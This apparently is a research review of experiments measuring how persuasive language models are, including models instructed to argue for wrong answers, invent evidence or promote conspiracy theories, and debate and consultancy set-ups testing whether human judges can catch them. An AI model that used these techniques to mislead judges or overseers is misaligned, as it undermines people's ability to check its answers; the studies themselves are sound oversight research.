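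The information prompt from the British experiments does not always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used it in two experiments with 19,145 American participants, on the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The researchers measured how much a conversation changed the share of people who took the model's side. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised this effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 percentage points to 20, but cut it for GPT-5 from 20 to 11.

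Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Using more sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change. Suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association, though a model may be more likely to suggest this to someone it has already persuaded. So extra information often helps persuasion, but the size of the benefit depends on the model and what it would have written otherwise.

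### Persuasion and accuracy

If models persuade partly by making many claims, it matters whether those claims are true. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample of the claims. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

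Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. This is somewhat reassuring about scale, because if a larger model is more persuasive because it knows more, its arguments may also contain more truth.

Changes in post-training had a less reassuring pattern.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
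| Selecting replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The information prompt similarly lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. Because the prompt also increased the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate claims rose much more sharply than their share. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two at most under other prompts. It also made more accurate claims, roughly 15 instead of fewer than 8.

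More capable commercial models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. It would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, or nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

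These results could mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones, or that a model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones and make more mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. This did not make it more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. The estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims.

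In the fabrication test, however, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. That change may be too small to show an effect, even if false claims are considerably more persuasive.

Anthropic had reached a different result in 2024. The most persuasive of the four prompts in its experiment let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. The two findings may be compatible. None of Anthropic's other three prompts asked specifically for facts and statistics, so permission to invent them may have led the models to include more. The comparison prompt in the British test already asked for facts and evidence, so permission to fabricate could add little.

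The experiment with expert debaters suggests that whether a claim is true makes little difference to how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and that both kinds left people feeling that they had learned something. They also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

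Optimising a model for persuasion can therefore make it less accurate even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. If listeners don't penalise false claims, the model becomes more persuasive by making more claims, whether or not it has enough true ones, and gains nothing by avoiding false ones.

### Newer models

Commercial models seem to have become more persuasive between generations, but not in step with their general capability. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared models from mid-2025 with a campaign video. On immigration, conversations with the models increased support for the models' side by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older model, Claude 3.5, and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains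 in capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

Their comparison between developers complicates this. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the effect was 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 for GPT-5, 15 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok 4. The margins of error are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok roughly last in the first experiment, which used mostly older models. Yet Grok 4 had scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. General ability alone probably doesn't explain why Claude was more persuasive than Grok.

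The ranking was similar in the experiments with debaters, which ran until May 2026. *Superpersuasion; self-sustaining AI; paths to ASI* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, reports that the strongest persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Scale and post-training are again hard to separate, but the consistent differences between companies fit the earlier finding that two models of similar scale can differ greatly in how well they persuade.

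### From opinions to wrong answers

Someone who comes to support a higher minimum wage after talking to a model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the model may have given them good reasons. An average change in opinion can't show whether the reasons were good.

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued both sides of an issue, always against the participant's initial view. It raised support for a policy by 26 points among opponents and raised opposition by 12 points among supporters. The two groups contained different people, so the gap between these figures doesn't show which side had the better case. But the model evidently didn't need the better case to be persuasive, since it won a substantial number of people over to each side.

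Participants also had a different task from a judge who checks a model's answers. They received the same payment whatever they came to believe, and nobody told them to look for errors. A judge with a bonus for correct decisions might read more sceptically. A change in opinion is also different from accepting an answer. A move from 35 to 45 on a 100-point scale counts as a large effect in these experiments, but the person stays on the same side of the issue.

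Experiments with petitions provide direct evidence that what changes people's opinions may not change their decisions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask participants to sign real petitions. Conversations in their first experiment increased signing by 12.8 points. But across 15 combinations of model and prompt, those that most increased support for a petition were no better at getting people to sign it (correlation 0.05). The information prompt had almost three times the effect of other prompts on support, but about the same effect on signing. Signing a petition isn't a judgement about truth either, since people may need motivation more than reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model that changes opinions most will also persuade a judge to accept the largest number of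 wrong answers.

In one respect, these experiments apply better to judges than to everyday chatbot users, because judges have to read a model's arguments as part of their job. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a general-purpose chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had changed opinions only about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of participants never encountered it.

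Knowing the correct answer can protect people from persuasion, at least in easy cases. As a control, Anthropic showed participants arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and their opinions hardly changed. Participants already knew these facts, whereas the questions in the political experiments usually had no correct answer. Judges who check a capable model's work often face a different situation, because the question has a correct answer but they don't know it.

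## Persuasion experiments on questions with known answers

In a quiz, researchers can have an adviser argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, which lets them measure both the true positive rate, $t$, and the false positive rate, $f$.

### Arguing both sides of a quiz

For the main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned a reward for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either one of the remaining 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders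 earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

Both kinds of persuader defended the same wrong answers to the same pool of questions, so a difference in $f$ can't come from one kind defending wrong answers that were harder to spot. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3.

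| Persuader | Right answers accepted ($t$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Gap ($t - f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |
| Paid humans, trivia and illusions only | 89.8% | 28.2% | 61.5 points |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusions only | 91.9% | 34.7% | 57.2 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. The discrimination gap was therefore about seven points smaller for Claude than for the humans.

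Part of this is a ceiling effect, because human persuaders already got quiz takers to accept 85% of right answers, which left Claude little room to do better. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this. Claude's odds of getting a quiz taker to accept a right answer were 1.36 times a human persuader's, and its odds for a wrong answer were 1.54 times as high. For DeepSeek the figures were 1.29 and 1.35. So both models seem somewhat better than humans at arguing for any answer, right or wrong, and quiz takers don't seem to raise their standard to compensate. DeepSeek's lead was statistically significant only for wrong answers, and it is less certain than Claude's because the human persuaders it was compared with came from the earlier experiment.

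The gaps in the table are also due in large part to what quiz takers already knew. People who took the first quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Someone who ignored the persuader would therefore choose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, a 40-point gap.

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of quiz takers who had a persuader with that of quiz takers who worked alone. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by 7.8 when they argued for wrong ones. Claude raised it by 12.2 and lowered it by 15.1. If good and bad advice were equally common, quiz takers would have done slightly better alone than with Claude. The accuracy figures don't exactly match the acceptance rates, so it is best not to combine the two.

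As a share of the answers they could have changed, right arguments were about twice as effective as wrong ones for both Claude and the human persuaders. The raw point changes don't show this advantage because a persuader can correct only answers that would otherwise have been wrong, about 30% in this quiz, and can mislead only people who would otherwise have been right. Claude's 12.2 points are about 41% of the answers it could have corrected, and its 15.1 points are about 22% of those it could have made wrong. For the human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. Claude's lead over people was still proportionally larger for wrong answers.

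Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for a human, and used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. Liu and colleagues estimated how much of Claude's lead in persuasiveness, about eight points, could be due to different features of its writing. The clearest effect came from extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which accounted for about 1.5 points. Length might account for much more, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on. DeepSeek used extreme words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so sounding certain can't fully explain Claude's lead.

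### When the truth has an advantage

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, focused on conversations in which the participant initially disagreed with the adviser, which excludes people who would have chosen the adviser's answer anyway. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. Many of the wrong answers were tempting, since people got only about half of these questions right on average.

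The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the models which answer to argue for and allowed them to make things up. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and in the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the participant had been very unsure about, and the model's success at persuasion did not detectably depend on whether it argued for the right answer. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded 82% of participants when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in the opening conversations, which were about questions that participants felt sure of, the model succeeded 84% of the time with right answers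 and 57% with wrong ones across the two experiments combined.

Jones and colleagues pooled the data from all four experiments and estimate that the truth advantage was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their initial answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The increase came from participants who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. Its chance of correcting participants who were initially wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

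This is little comfort to anyone who relies on human checking, because judges are most likely to be unsure about the questions on which they most need a model's help. Confidence was also a poor sign of accuracy. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability knew more of the answers but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

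The third experiment also tested the effect of the argument itself. Some participants talked with GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The figures below show acceptance among participants who disagreed with the adviser during the first four questions and never learned the true answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
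| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation made wrong answers more persuasive, but it helped right answers far more. Participants could distinguish good advice from bad when they were given arguments, but not when they were given only hints. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their participants could only read an explanation, while participants in this experiment could question the adviser. Participants in this experiment also felt confident about the questions they discussed, so the result may not hold for judges who know little about the subject. Advisers in these early conversations were either always right or always wrong, so trust built up over the conversations could have contributed to the result, although the later results suggest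 that it didn't contribute much.

### Human persuaders and models

The fourth experiment was the best test of whether a truth advantage depends on who is arguing. The fifth conversation used questions that participants were highly confident about, and the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, a clearly significant truth advantage of 32 points. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a 15-point advantage that narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$).

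These results don't establish that the truth matters less when a model does the arguing, because one result can be significant and another non-significant without the two differing significantly. When Jones and colleagues tested the difference directly, it was not significant ($p = 0.27$). With 123 final conversations with humans and 140 with GPT-5, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

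If the difference is real, one likely reason is that people are bad at defending what they don't believe. The human persuaders had taken the same quiz beforehand. When they had to argue against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own initial answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, and that gap was not significant. So people arguing for a wrong answer were more convincing when they had chosen it themselves than when they thought it was false.

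Human persuaders conceded that the other side was right in 6% of conversations, often in their first message. When the participant had initially disagreed with them, persuaders who conceded succeeded in only 5 of 29 conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues also suggest that strong persuaders may be able to argue any position convincingly. If so, the truth advantage would shrink as models improve. Their experiments can't confirm this, because each used a single model.

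### What feedback does to judges

Participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. GPT-4.5 persuaded them in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if it had been right in the first four, and still 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four, even though participants then rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the model's record made no difference, with success rates of 90% and 89%.

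The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made the last question much harder for the adviser. On that question, the adviser always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in, with an average confidence of 95%, so all the figures below are false positive rates. The adviser's record covers only the four earlier conversations.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
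|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of participants to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for a model that had been right four times. The ten-point difference is well within what chance could produce, so there is no sign that a bad record made the model more or less persuasive.

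Feedback protected participants from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept the good adviser's errors. When participants knew that the model had been right four times, they accepted its first error 67% of the time, compared with 38% when they could not know this.

A more capable model is right more often, and judges who learn this have good reason to trust it more. They could then find its remaining errors harder to reject, even if its wrong explanations are no better than before. Judges could also make the opposite error and keep distrusting a model that has improved. An experiment that hides the adviser's identity and track record leaves out both effects.

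Jones and colleagues found less evidence that trust builds with ordinary use. In the fourth experiment, before GPT-5 had any record, it succeeded in 83% of the first conversations where the participant disagreed. A perfect record raised this to 90%, not a significant increase, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%. They conclude that people start out trusting models and lose that trust when they see errors. Human advisers gained nothing from a good record, perhaps because their explanations were unconvincing even when their answers were right.

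Liu and colleagues found that judges can become harder to mislead over the course of a quiz. Acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, or 14 points over ten questions, while acceptance of its right answers hardly changed. DeepSeek's results were similar, but human persuaders' success didn't decline. The fall was steepest among judges who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the model argued against it. Liu and colleagues think these judges had caught the model in an error and learned from it.

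That is hard to reconcile with the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants resisted many of the false claims in the early conversations and then trusted the adviser just as much in the last one. But Liu's quiz takers had twice as many conversations and, unlike Jones's participants, earned money for correct answers. The models' repetitive style may also have put people off. Whatever the reason, the total effect over ten questions was modest, and Claude's average $f$ was still 46%.

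### Misleading people with accurate claims

If wrong explanations rely on false statements, they should be less persuasive when the model is made accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated check against web sources classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for the theory nearly always meant arguing for the wrong answer.

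The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The first two versions, which were allowed to invent evidence, showed no significant difference in persuasiveness between arguing for the theory and arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

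Instructing the model to be accurate cut the false share of its supporting claims from 23% to 6% and reduced its success at promoting theories by more than half, but it remained about as good at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote the theory, the model didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as before. The failures to promote the theory and the smaller effect in the remaining conversations each seem to account for roughly half of the overall reduction.

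The arguments that remained were still somewhat persuasive. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average. A model can mention suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, much like the adviser in Kovařík and Carey's theory who presents only the evidence for one side. A judge who checks each claim separately would find little to object to.

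Real sources can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's help. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician adopted its answer 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% with one. Both rates were higher with citations, but the difference was larger for $f$, so the gap between the rates fell from 26 points to 12. Reviewers judged afterwards which answers had support, so those answers may have differed in other ways. Still, citations appear to have made physicians less careful when they had been right and the model was wrong.

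Correction was effective in the conspiracy experiments. After the first study, misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, and their belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. But this kind of correction requires someone who knows which claims are wrong, and a judge working alone doesn't know that.

### Is there a trend?

Most of these experiments measure how persuasive one or two models were, so they don't show how persuasiveness changes with capability. Comparing results across papers doesn't reliably show this either, because the papers count different groups of people. The 46% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes quiz takers who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, while the 63% figure for GPT-5 includes only people who were sure of the right answer.

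Even for one model, $f$ varies widely. Participants accepted 96% of wrong answers from GPT-4.5 when they were unsure and knew the model had been right four times, and 21% when they were sure and knew it had been wrong four times. In Liu's quiz, leaving out the forecasting questions lowered the human persuaders' $f$ by seven points, more than DeepSeek's lead over them.

Wrong explanations were already persuasive before the current generation of models. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines before and after seeing explanations by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. A recent model's success in persuading people of wrong answers is therefore not by itself evidence that wrong explanations have become more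 persuasive.

The fourth conspiracy study comes closer to measuring one. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models from the leading developers. All four models had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. GPT-4o from the second study is included for comparison.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | False share of its supporting claims |
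|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 points | 97% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 4% |

The most striking difference is in the models' willingness to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite its instructions, and belief in it fell. This result is weak evidence of how convincing GPT-5.2 would be if it made an honest mistake, because it could evidently identify most of the theories as false. Refusing to argue for claims it identifies as false can't protect judges from errors it doesn't detect.

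The three models that followed their instructions raised belief by 20 points on average, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. They were also better at debunking, with an average effect of 20 points, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. If these increases reflect capability, newer models have improved about equally at arguing for true and false claims. Inventing more evidence doesn't seem to be the reason, since Claude had the largest effect and its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok.

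But GPT-4o's participants came from a separate sample and were about ten years older on average. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation, which tends to make models more persuasive in political experiments. Costello and colleagues describe the three models' effects as broadly similar to GPT-4o's. The comparison therefore suggests a rise in persuasiveness but doesn't establish it.

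Jones and colleagues' change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 suggests one possible cause of such a rise. On the questions common to all their experiments, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also flattered participants much less (in 8% of conversations instead of 40%) and made more statements that were misleading but not false. Across their experiments, models persuaded only 8% of the people who disagreed with them when they conceded, compared with 71% when they didn't. A model that follows instructions more reliably will therefore mislead more people when told to. But never conceding probably made GPT-5 only a few percentage points more persuasive, and this gain wouldn't apply to a model that is free to concede.

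An experiment with medical questions avoids the problem of instructed lying by letting the models choose their own answers. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the American medical licensing examination, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers.

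| Model | Model's accuracy | Changes from wrong to right | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, first stage of post-training | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
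| Tülu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

The more accurate models helped more and did no more harm, which is good news for a clinician choosing which model to consult. The most harmful model was a small one that was wrong half the time. The last two rows also compare a model before and after training on preferences between responses. Both harmful and helpful changes were less common after training.

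These are shares of all answers, however, so they combine how often a model was wrong with how convincing it was when wrong. GPT-5.1 made less than a third as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B but caused almost as many harmful changes. Each of its errors may have been more convincing, but participants also abandoned right answers after reading analyses that reached the right conclusion. Across all models, 5.6% of initially correct participants abandoned their answer when the model was right, and 10.3% did when it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues don't report this split for each model, and GPT-5.1 caused only a handful of harmful changes.

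Sample size is a serious obstacle for any experiment of this kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $f$ from 40% to 50%, researchers need judgements of nearly 400 wrong answers from each model. If a model is wrong 13% of the time, as GPT-5.1 was, that takes about 3,000 questions and answers per model. Cheng and colleagues had 939 in total across all eight models. As models become more accurate, researchers need more questions to collect enough of the errors that models make by themselves, which is a practical reason why so many researchers assign the wrong answers instead.

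## Human judges of consultancy and debate over a hidden text

Judges' prior knowledge explained much of the discrimination gap in Liu's quiz, and assigning the wrong answers doesn't control for that knowledge. Another group of experiments removes most of it by asking about a story that only the advisers can read.

### How the experiments work

The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Researchers use its old science fiction stories, which are about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long and which few judges will have read. They keep only questions that everyone answered correctly with unlimited reading time but that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. They also cut the four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A session then goes as follows:

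1. The adviser reads the whole story. The judge sees only the question and the two answers.
2. In consultancy, chance decides which answer the single adviser (the consultant) has to defend, so about half of all consultants argue for the wrong one. In debate, two advisers defend one answer each.
3. The advisers make their case over several rounds and can quote from the story. Software marks the quotations that match the text word for word.
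4. The judge, who in many sessions can ask questions along the way, chooses an answer and says how confident they are.

The check stops an adviser from passing off an invented quotation as genuine, but an adviser can still quote selectively or lie about the rest of the story.

Because consultants defend right and wrong answers equally often, a judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of $t$ and $1 - f$. The discrimination gap follows directly:

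$$t - f = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

So 75% accuracy means a gap of 50 points, and 50% accuracy means no gap at all.

### Skilled people and GPT-4 as advisers

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University ran 413 such sessions in 2023 for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people took part as advisers and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team. The researchers used skilled people as stand-ins for future models and, for comparison, also had GPT-4 advise human judges. Hiding the story worked as intended, since judges in 91% of debates started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

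| Adviser | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | Right answers accepted from consultants ($t$) | Wrong answers accepted from consultants ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 13% |
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 40% |

(The 88% follows from the other figures if exactly half of the human consultants had the wrong answer.)

When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant, but the ten-point difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was significant ($p = 0.04$). The rise in $f$ from 13% to 40% is stronger evidence. Each percentage is based on only about 40 or 50 wrong answers, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference even in samples that small.

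Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer than when it argued for a right one. Michael and colleagues think this is because a judge who caught the model in a clumsy lie could reject its answer, while a judge who never caught it lying still couldn't be sure it was honest. They also note that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 26% of what it quoted as a consultant was a repeat, so it differed from people in much more than skill at persuasion. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, and the participants changed over those months.

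Judges' mistakes with human advisers suggest why greater skill might affect consultancy and debate differently. In 52% of consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer overlooked important evidence. More skilled consultants should hide evidence better, and more skilled honest debaters should overlook less of it. But dishonest debaters would improve too, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from the error counts whether judges of debate would make more or fewer mistakes.

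Debate was also quicker, taking 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4 for consultancy, and it revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, which gave the advisers no chance to answer their reasoning.

### Optimised models as advisers

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which all the advisers were models. For the main human study they used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, and chose the most persuasive of 16 candidates for each argument. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. In each of a session's three rounds, a consultant could write up to 300 words and two debaters up to 150 each, so that judges read about the same amount in both set-ups. The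 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and got no feedback after their initial training.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No advice | 60% | 48% |

Human and model judges both did best with debate, and humans did better than models throughout. In consultancy, the discrimination gap was 56 points for humans and 8 for models. People who saw no arguments got 60% right, so the questions themselves may hint at the answers. However, Khan and colleagues measured that 60% later, using a different set of 24 questions.

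Khan and colleagues show the human results for correct and incorrect consultants only in a chart, but their other reported numbers narrow down the values. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of these errors the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from an incorrect consultant. If half of the consultants were incorrect, $f$ was at least 33% and at most about 44%, since a higher $f$ would require $t$ to exceed 100%. Under the same assumption, $t$ was between 89% and 100%.

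| Adviser judged by people | $t$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no selection | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | 89–100% | 33–44% |
| Skilled people | about 88% | 40% |

Optimised GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have misled judges about as often as the New York debaters did, and far more often than GPT-4. However, the New York judges learned the correct answer after each session and could continue a session for as long as they wanted. Either condition could have lowered $f$, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

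Letting judges ask questions did not change their accuracy in debate. In consultancy, they often used their questions to look for evidence against the consultant's answer. If none appeared, judges struggled to tell an honest consultant, who had no such evidence to offer, from a dishonest one who was withholding it.

Judges had some sense of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold they tried.

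### Making the advisers more persuasive

To find out how accuracy changes as advisers improve, Khan and colleagues compared several base models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, and strengthened them with two techniques. In best-of-N sampling, the adviser generated up to 32 candidate arguments. A scoring model without access to the story evaluated each one next to a dummy reply from the other side, and kept the argument that made it most likely to choose the adviser's answer. In critique and refinement, a critic with access to the story wrote up to 16 critiques of an argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the adviser rewrote the argument in response.

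The researchers measured persuasiveness by win rate, how often the judge chooses the adviser's answer. Every adviser defended both answers to each question, so no adviser gained an advantage from having the easier side. The win rate includes wins for both correct and incorrect answers, so a high win rate doesn't by itself show whether the adviser persuaded judges honestly or dishonestly.

Debaters' win rates depend on their opponents, so Khan and colleagues converted them to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If debaters A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, then

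$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Twenty versions of four models competed in a debate tournament, with 291 questions per match. A rating lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, so GPT-4 Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them. The base model affected ratings the most. Best-of-N helped more than critique and refinement, but the gain levelled off at around N = 16 for GPT-4 Turbo.

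Each version then debated a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters had a higher rating. Khan and colleagues also rated debaters separately for defending right and wrong answers, and the advantage of defending the right answer was larger for stronger debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultant's win rate rose.

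These trends come from model judges, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. The trend in debate also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. The main human study used advisers of only one strength, so it can't show a trend.

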